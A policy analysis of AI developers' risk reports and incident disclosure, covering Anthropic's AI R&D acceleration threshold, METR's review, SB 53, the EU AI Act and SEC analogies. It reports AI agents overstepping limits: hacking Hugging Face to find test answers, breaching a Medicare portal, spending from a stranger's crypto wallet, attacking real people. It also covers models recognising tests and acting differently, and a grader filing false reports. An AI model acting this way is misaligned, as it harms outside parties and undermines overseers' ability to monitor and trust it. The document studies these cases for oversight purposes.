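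*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included useful details that the others left out. All three were weak on examples of the test material and on the full testing conditions. Without knowing those conditions, a reader couldn't tell whether a reported score of 62% should have been 78%.

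The broader *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on many kinds of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the drop may be due to changes in the questions and the addition of companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. The researchers found that companies tend to publish evaluation results but reveal little about their methods, give outsiders too small a role, and make the tests hard to reproduce. Companies also report too little about how many test questions their models had already seen in training.

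All five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle of the index. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid the bottom but have little to gain from reaching the top. An official who compared each developer's report with those of its main competitors would therefore see nothing unusual in the omissions.

SB 53 won't fill many of these gaps, because it requires large developers to summarize their risk assessments and results but doesn't require this much detail. A regulator could use STREAM's criteria as a list of questions for developers, but it would have to keep some answers private, because a sample test question about making a weapon could itself be dangerous. STREAM's first version also covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, and a developer could meet every criterion while describing a poor test.

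### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's risk report of August 14, 2026 offers a rare chance to compare what a developer told the public with what it wrote privately. The 186-page report covers Anthropic's models up to July 15. One section discusses the danger that AI will speed up AI research. If each model helps to build the next, much more capable models could arrive before anyone knows how to test or control them.

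Anthropic's policy contains an early warning threshold for this danger. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the version in force since July. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress in its models' capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as low. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated the claim about speed to investors, saying that the company saw early signs of acceleration but didn't yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

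METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of METR's findings, quotes from both versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

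The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. METR later gave a range of 1.3 to 3 for its own estimate of a related quantity. If there were a 90% chance that the true figure behind an estimate of 1.97 lay in that range, the chance that it exceeded two would be about 48%, assuming a lognormal distribution. Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high would lower that chance somewhat. Still, few people who read "not yet" would have guessed that the chance was anywhere close to 50%.

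In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. That threshold is supposed to be crossed before a model is unsafe, while there is still time to prepare. METR therefore disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold, not about whether the models were unsafe.

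### How METR estimated the acceleration

On the same day, after about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, METR published a separate estimate of how fast the company was improving its models by October. The main evidence it could publish comes from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, describes Anthropic's internal version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks.

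The index uses item response theory, a technique that examiners developed to compare students who sat different tests. In its simplest form, the chance that a model with capability *C* solves a task of difficulty *D* is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* is how sharply the chance changes as the gap between *C* and *D* grows. Nobody observes *C* or *D* directly, so researchers look for the values that best fit all the test results. They then plot *C* against the date of each model and fit two straight lines, one for the earlier models and one for the later ones. The acceleration is

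slope of the later line / slope of the earlier line

METR's main result is that the capability of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. For example, the ratio would be 1.9 if capability had risen by 10 points a year before that date and by 19 points a year afterward.

The interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on how far apart easy and hard tasks are on the scale. Suppose one model masters the medium tasks and the next masters the hard ones. The advance is huge if the hard tasks are much harder than the medium ones, and modest if they are only slightly harder. The test results don't show which is true. Under other assumptions about difficulty, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well,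 as Brinsa reports. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger.

METR combined the index with interviews and other internal evidence. Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were now improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They thought AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, still slightly below two, but that figure is as rough as the two estimates it's based on.

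These findings leave some doubt about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks it had. However, the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which may have been higher than the average rate METR used. For example, if the average was 10 points a year but the fastest sustained rate was 12, progress of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the fastest rate. Also, METR's estimate is for October, while Anthropic was describing July.

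A reader could also easily confuse different kinds of speed-up. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa points out that a researcher who sets up ten times as many experiments may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiments may all fail. Cotra shows how a figure like 12 could be compatible with total progress only doubling. More computing power also improves models, so the methods for using it would have to improve two to three times as fast to double total progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and computing power matter equally, researchers' labor would have to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times, and by more as the easy ideas run out.

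A company could therefore cite a figure of 12 to impress investors and a figure below 2 to reassure regulators without stating anything false. An official would have to ask what each number measures and what it is compared with.

### What METR could not publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the overall conclusions but not most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the missing material includes the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Cotra adds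 that METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are also missing.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His reason for the redactions is plausible, since the evidence concerns how to build better models faster, and a competitor that used it could add to the danger. But it only justifies keeping the evidence from the public, because a regulator could read it without publishing it.

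METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The public now had to take METR's word, rather than Anthropic's, about Anthropic's pace of research. That is an improvement, because METR isn't paid for its assessments and has no product to sell. In an Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) note that information about the technology and its risks has otherwise come mainly from the AI companies.

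Anthropic's position soon changed. Cotra notes that in the first week of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

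| Source | What it covers | Estimate or statement | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report | July 2026 | Faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Everyone, from August 14 |
| Anthropic's private risk report | July 2026 | Just below two, plausibly above | METR; the public learned of it on November 5 |
| METR's assessment | October 2026 | About two, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising | Everyone, without most of the key evidence |
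| Anthropic's share-offering filing | Early November 2026 | "May imminently meet" the threshold | Everyone |
| Anthropic's amended filing | November 10, 2026 | Threshold met, based on expected progress | Everyone |

Because the policy counts expected progress, Anthropic could announce that it had met the threshold without admitting that its July models had crossed it. Outsiders can't easily test a claim about what a company expects. METR's report may have prompted the change, or Anthropic's lawyers may have worried about leaving an important fact out of a prospectus, but the five-day gap between the two documents doesn't prove either.

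The November statement also isn't a correction of the August report, so a researcher who counted errors by looking for formal restatements, as Kubic did for the SEC, would not count this case. The case is public only because METR read both versions.

### Could a careful reader have noticed?

METR's earlier work shows which problems a reader can find in the text alone. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it.

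METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have rejected it on the evidence in the original report alone. It agreed because its own later tests suggested that the model couldn't do the research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

A careful outsider could have raised most of these objections without special access. But Anthropic had also mistakenly counted a missing answer to a survey question as a "no", which a reader who saw only the totals could not have known. An updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also noted that models had become too capable for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests and that the company's case depended substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

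By August, a reader could again tell that the evidence was weak. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's commentary written the day after the report came out, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because models had reached the top of its best tests. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights two results for an unreleased model that Anthropic called Model 2. On a test of whether a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released. But on the company's capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz took to be about a month's progress. A reader could use the first result to argue that research was speeding up and the second to argue that it wasn't.

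Readers of earlier documents had the same difficulty. In *wunan's shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, wunan passed on a complaint that an earlier Anthropic system card contained very little to rule out a dramatic acceleration, because the company's tests of AI research ability were all close to their limits and heavy users of the model among its staff reported a median twofold speed-up. Others doubted the staff's figures, because an earlier METR study had found that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Neither side could settle the argument from what Anthropic had published.

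Anthropic had also given a reassuring explanation that readers couldn't check. When Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessors, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, quotes Anthropic's admission that this was its most direct evidence and the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

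The experts' reactions suggest that the public record wasn't enough. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz writes that a reader using only the public models could have argued that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump at Mythos. A recent system card had given an estimate of about 1.7, and adding newer internal models raised it to 1.9. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised by METR's result, and thinks that others should have believed the insiders who kept warning that progress was speeding up. This criticism of forecasters is reasonable, but an official can't act against a developer only because its employees sound worried.

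A careful reader could therefore have seen that Anthropic hadn't supported its claim well, but not that its private estimate was just below two. A regulator might have learned this by asking Anthropic in writing for its central estimate and the probability that the true figure exceeds two. SEC staff routinely ask companies for this kind of detail, and Anthropic had already written down most of the answer. A regulator could have asked without the 11 weeks of access METR had, but it would have needed a law requiring the developer to answer, which California's doesn't expressly do, and a penalty large enough to discourage a misleading reply.

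### When the developer admits a problem

A public risk report can reveal a safety problem if the developer has found it and decides to disclose it. In the same August report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for some traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most news coverage led with other matters. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from models that act against their developers' intentions from "very low" to "low".

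Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad but hadn't expected Anthropic to reveal them all, and was somewhat reassured, assuming the company wasn't leaving out the worst. A regulator would want to protect this openness, because a developer that is punished whenever it admits a failure will look for fewer failures. But the filters had been off for eleven months before Anthropic noticed, and an official who read every document the company published during that time would not have learned about it.

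### Models that recognize a test

Even if a developer answered every question in STREAM and published every estimate with its range, its tests could still mislead, because current models often recognize that they are in a test and might behave differently when they don't. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this kind of change as part of a wider weakening of the properties that let people monitor AI systems.

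Suppose that a model does something harmful in 10% of the situations where it sees no sign of a test, and never does so when it suspects one. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation trials, evaluators would see harmful behavior in an average of 0.4% of trials (4% × 10%). In 100 trials, they would have a 67% chance of seeing none at all (0.996¹⁰⁰). They could then report honestly and in full detail that they saw no harmful behavior, even though the model would still do something harmful in 10% of real situations where it didn't suspect a test.

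That is close to the worst case, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may dismiss it or behave the same way regardless, as Anthropic says it wants its models to do. To judge a clean result, a reader needs to know how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test, and developers report little about this.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, looks at what Anthropic published about the released version of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that it was treating a situation as a test. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavior audit, Anthropic found such signs and linked them to a substantive choice the model had made. The figure for Opus 5.5, an earlier model, was 36%. Anthropic deserves credit for measuring this, but cheema complains that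 it gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The 43% can't be compared directly with AISI's 96%, because AISI counted cases where the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected a choice.

An official could ask the developer to run the same tests with and without suppressing the model's internal activity linked to recognizing a test, and to report the difference. This check is imperfect because suppressing that activity could change the model's behavior in other ways. More realistic tests would also help, though developers would have to keep improving them as models became better at spotting artificial ones. Detailed reporting could make this harder, because later models may learn what a test looks like by training on the published questions and scenarios.

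Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise by tampering with software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

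A developer could dismiss an alarming test result by pointing out that the model thought the people involved weren't real, but in the July incident the model's targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of a problem even if the model thought nobody was real.

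## Do incident reports tell regulators what went wrong?

A real incident can be better evidence of danger than a test result because it shows how the model behaves outside the test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems, and American and European officials later demanded information from both companies. But officials mostly depend on developers to tell them about incidents, and they learned of at least one that year almost three months late. No AI law seems to have clearly required a report on any of OpenAI's cases.

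### Four steps between an incident and an official

Before an official can learn what went wrong, the developer has to notice the incident, class it as one the law covers, report it in time and describe it fully. The share of incidents that get through all four steps is

share = *n* × *c* × *t* × *d*

where *n* is the share of incidents the developer notices, *c* the share of those it classes as reportable, *t* the share of those it reports on time, and *d* the share of those reports that describe the incident fully. A developer that manages 80% at every step sounds fairly reliable, but officials would get a prompt and full report on only 41% of its incidents (0.8⁴). A developer that notices 30% of its incidents can't do better than 30% overall, however honest it is.

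AI developers have more trouble noticing incidents than most companies that file with the SEC. A retailer normally knows what it sold, but an AI developer may run billions of tests and training exercises, most of which no person reads.

### What the laws count as an incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
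- A catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

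Only the provision on deception can apply before people are hurt or the damage is enormous.

According to the law firm ZwillGen, all frontier developers, including those too small to be fined, must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report only has to give the incident's date, why it qualifies as critical, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

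The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly. It covers a malfunction that leads, even indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of models with systemic risk must report these incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice turns this into deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

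| Consequence | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Developers that sign the Code also promise updates while the incident continues and a final report after they resolve it. California's system has no such follow-up, so officials there could have only a first report that the developer wrote before it understood the cause.

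### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of who knew what and when.

One OpenAI team had seen early signs in late May, when it noticed an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) using an improvised message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. On July 5, other staff began responding to a security problem the agents had caused on OpenAI's own network. The people leading that response didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. They fixed what they had found, the tests resumed, and within days the agents were attacking Hugging Face.

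Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI's alarm went off three days later. OpenAI's staff connected the two events on July 20, and the company told Hugging Face and the public on July 21.

California officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The reason is clear for three of the four kinds of reportable incident, because the hack apparently injured nobody and there is no sign that it did close to $1 billion of damage.

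Whether the provision on deception applied is more debatable. The models got around OpenAI's controls, and the test was meant to measure their hacking skills, not to provoke deception of OpenAI. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which sounds like an admission that the risk was higher than it had thought. But a model can break through a barrier without deceiving anyone, and officials may have read the provision that way. They may also have thought that the hack didn't show a large enough increase in the risk of a catastrophe. Under either reading, a developer doesn't have to report a model that escapes and attacks another company, provided that the model does so openly and the damage is limited.

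Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have enacted his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to report an incident within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm, for example because a model acted without a user asking it to. The Hugging Face hack might well have qualified.

Even a better definition would have left it unclear when the 15-day reporting period began. If OpenAI discovered the problem when its team saw the first signs in late May, the report would have been due around mid-June, weeks before the attack. If it discovered the problem on July 20, the report would have been due on August 4. OpenAI didn't publish its full explanation until August 26, so a report filed on August 4 could have covered what the models did but probably not much about why.

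### The Medicare breach

A month before the Hugging Face hack, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November to reconstruct what happened next.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. On June 19 the agent got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed at the time. The company's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing what OpenAI described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

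On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, about a "security vulnerability", using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The email said that an OpenAI model had used the flaw to read internal files, and that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Agency staff saw the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the country's senior cybersecurity officials heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

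Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell Australia about the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the breach. Its security team took up to 54 days to record the breach, and OpenAI then took at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia.

SB 53's 15-day limit would have made little difference, even if it had applied. OpenAI would have had to report by August 27 at the latest, two weeks before it sent its email, so Australia would have learned of the breach within 69 days instead of after 83. Most of the delay occurred because OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, and a reporting deadline doesn't address that.

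Australia was responsible for the nine days that passed after the email. A report does little good in an inbox that staff check once a day and that has no fast route to senior officials. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a dedicated channel for incident reports, which AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes as a hotline. But if an AI agent attacked the website of an agency in another country, that agency wouldn't necessarily hear anything through this channel.

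### Nineteen published cases

After the hack, OpenAI began disclosing incidents voluntarily, though others sometimes reported them first. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behavior.

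The six cases of AI misbehavior that OpenAI published on September 16 included attempts to hide mistakes, invent data and act without permission (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). OpenAI's new framework covers unauthorized actions, attempts to evade oversight, and agents coordinating without approval. None of these has to injure anyone to count, so OpenAI's voluntary definition of an incident is much broader than California's compulsory one. OpenAI also introduced a new process for staff to report safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

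OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases by October 16. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most had occurred in May or June and that OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. The four newest cases all occurred in June, and OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September. In one, a model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to complete a task.

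The table gives the dates for several of OpenAI's incidents.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI found it | Who made it public | When officials were told | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal breach | June 19 | By August 12 | The Australian government, in September | September 10, by email | No AI law did |
| Hospital bed data | June | Probably August or September | OpenAI, in October | Not publicly known | Apparently not |
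| Cryptocurrency payment | June 26 | September | OpenAI, in October | Not publicly known | Apparently not |
| Hugging Face hack | July | Early signs in late May; full connection on July 20 | Hugging Face on July 16; OpenAI admitted its role on July 21 | No notice before July 21 is publicly known | Not SB 53, according to the state; disputed in the EU |
| Wiki posts | Before September | Not publicly known | Outside researchers, on September 4 | Not publicly known | Apparently not |
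| False reports by a model used as a grader | October 6 | By October 16 | OpenAI, by October 16 | Not publicly known | Apparently not |

OpenAI found the October case within ten days, much faster than most of the earlier ones. By then it had improved its monitoring and extended it to all its evaluations and all reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards. One quick discovery doesn't prove that the monitoring now works well, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what it still misses. OpenAI had also refined its monitoring tools with the hack in mind, so they may be better at detecting similar hacks than new kinds of problems.

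In the hospital case, OpenAI had another model grading the agent's answers, but it did not consistently flag the unauthorized download. A developer can therefore have an automated check on every run and still miss an incident like this.

### What OpenAI asked California to change

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Its proposal would extend the law to frontier models in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past an outside organization's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

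Compulsory monitoring would address the main cause of the delay in the Medicare case. The definition would also cover the Hugging Face hack, because the models obtained some private data, and it would probably cover the Medicare breach. But it might not cover the wiki posts or the cryptocurrency payment, in which the model took money rather than information. It also wouldn't cover an incident in which a model deceived OpenAI's own staff without harming anyone else, unless the existing provision on deception applied.

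OpenAI would benefit from a definition of a reportable incident that also binds its competitors and is narrow enough to keep the number of reports manageable. Still, it is odd that a company had to ask the state to make incidents like its own reportable. Lawmakers could start with the categories OpenAI already uses for its voluntary reports and decide which are serious enough to make reporting compulsory.

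### The investigations that followed

European officials appear to have started with documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced the questions in October. They covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. They concerned the Hugging Face hack and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations during testing.

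This is close to what SEC staff do when they review a filing, but the AI Office has much stronger powers if the answers don't satisfy it. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Among other things, the Commission wanted to know whether the models had attacked any organization based in the EU, so the voluntary accounts had apparently left even that unclear.

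The Commission may not have the power to act on what it learns. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so legal experts have questioned whether it applies to them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. If the exemption applies, the EU's rules would not cover the stage at which OpenAI's models have caused the most trouble.

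The origins of the American investigation are less clear. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had confirmed by early October that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also planned to make top executives testify.

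The companies had published many of these incidents themselves, and their accounts supplied much of what the FTC could have known about them. But Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI did, and independent researchers exposed the wiki posts. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) connects the investigation with scrutiny of incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. The FTC probably needed the companies' accounts for an investigation this broad, but they weren't the only thing that prompted it.

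The FTC has authority over unfair and deceptive business practices, so it presumably asked for marketing materials to compare what the companies told customers about safety with what happened inside the companies. The comparison is useful, but the investigation has the same limitation as an SEC review on behalf of investors, because the harm to Hugging Face and the Australian government did not come from being OpenAI's customers.

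In October, the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chair helps lead, also announced that all AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately. Curi writes that this was a response to an episode involving Anthropic and government systems. A task force's announcement is weaker than a statute, and it's unclear what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

### Cyberattacks that companies kept quiet

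Securities researchers have studied a similar problem for longer. Investors usually can't see that hackers have attacked a company, so managers can decide whether to disclose it. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, 2018) compares attacks that companies disclosed themselves with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered.

In the month an attack became known, the company's shares fell on average by about 0.7% if it had disclosed the attack and 3.6% if it had withheld it. Researchers concluded that managers tend to disclose the milder attacks and hide the worse ones. If AI developers do the same, an official who reads only voluntary reports will think incidents are less serious than they are.

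They also used the two price reactions to estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors think there is about a 40% chance that one happened. Silence protects the company less as investors grow more suspicious. Suppose an attack would reduce a company's value by 5% if investors were sure it had happened. If they think there is a 10% chance, the shares have already fallen by 0.5%, so disclosing it costs the company another 4.5%. If they think there is a 40% chance, the shares have already fallen by 2%, so disclosing it costs only another 3%.

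The comparison probably exaggerates how much worse the withheld attacks were. Investors may have punished companies for hiding an attack as well as for the attack itself, and outsiders are more likely to discover a large attack than a small one. The study also can't include attacks that nobody discovered, which could be minor ones that outsiders had no reason to notice or serious ones that companies hid well.

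OpenAI's behavior partly fits the pattern. It admitted its role in the Hugging Face hack after Hugging Face announced the break-in, and acknowledged the wiki posts after researchers described them. It then published many cases that no outsider seems to have known about. But by then, few people would have assumed the July hack was the only incident, so staying silent about the others would have protected OpenAI less than it would have in May.

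### Four business days

In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. The filing must describe the attack's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely material impact. The US attorney general can permit a delay to protect national security or public safety.

The SEC's four days run from the company's decision, not from the attack or its discovery. The SEC requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay", but a company that hasn't yet worked out what the hackers took can reasonably say it needs more time. SB 53's 15 days run from discovery, which is harder to postpone, although the events at OpenAI from May to July show how arguable it can be what counts as "discovery".

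Some companies reported more than the rule required. In January 2024, Microsoft filed a report about an attack by Russian state hackers and said it hadn't yet decided whether the attack was material. Other companies filed similar reports. That May, the head of the SEC division that reviews filings asked companies to put such reports under a different heading, because investors might otherwise assume that every attack was serious.

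Companies have mostly reported attacks quickly but with little detail. The law firm Paul Hastings examined 75 reports that 48 companies filed in roughly the first year of the rule. More than three-quarters came within eight days of the company discovering the attack, but fewer than a tenth described a material impact in any detail. Companies often don't know the impact that early, and they may worry that details would invite lawsuits or help the hackers. A company can also report an attack but omit the most serious facts, as the SEC alleged in two of its 2024 settlements over the SolarWinds hack.

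An AI regulator that set a short deadline could likewise expect prompt notice, which matters if a model is still attacking someone, but not an explanation. An explanation would require a second report some weeks later, and the developer would have to keep the agent's activity logs, details of the tools it could use, and records of what staff did when they noticed the incident. SB 53's requirements for an incident report mention none of these.

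### Why a careful developer may report more

From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incident reports it has reviewed, with the details anonymized. It will be tempting to treat the number of reports as a measure of safety. Suppose two developers run similar numbers of agents, and the law covers every incident in this example:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
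|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happen | 20 | 60 |
| Share the developer notices | 90% | 20% |
| Incidents it notices | 18 | 12 |
| Share of those it classes as reportable | 100% | 50% |
| Reports it files | 18 | 6 |

Suppose Developer A has a third as many incidents as Developer B but files three times as many reports. B files fewer because it monitors less of what its agents do and its lawyers read the definition of a reportable incident narrowly. It may not have lied to anyone. An official who investigated whichever developer filed more reports would pick the safer one.

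The 19 cases from OpenAI are hard to interpret for the same reason. Most happened in May and June, but hardly any were published before the summer and many were published in September and October. Sorting them by publication date could therefore make it look as though OpenAI's models had suddenly become more dangerous. OpenAI has since blocked its models from using the live internet during training and evaluation, so the drop in incidents after June may be real. But many of the spring incidents took months to find, so some from the autumn may still be undiscovered. Kubic's early figures for the SEC probably had the same weakness in their final year.

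A regulator could get more from the reports by asking each developer what share of its agents' activity it monitors and how long it took to notice each incident. It could also ask for an estimate of what the monitoring misses. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A developer could do something similar with two monitoring systems that work independently on the same records. If the first finds 30 incidents, the second finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

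30 × 20 / 12 = 50

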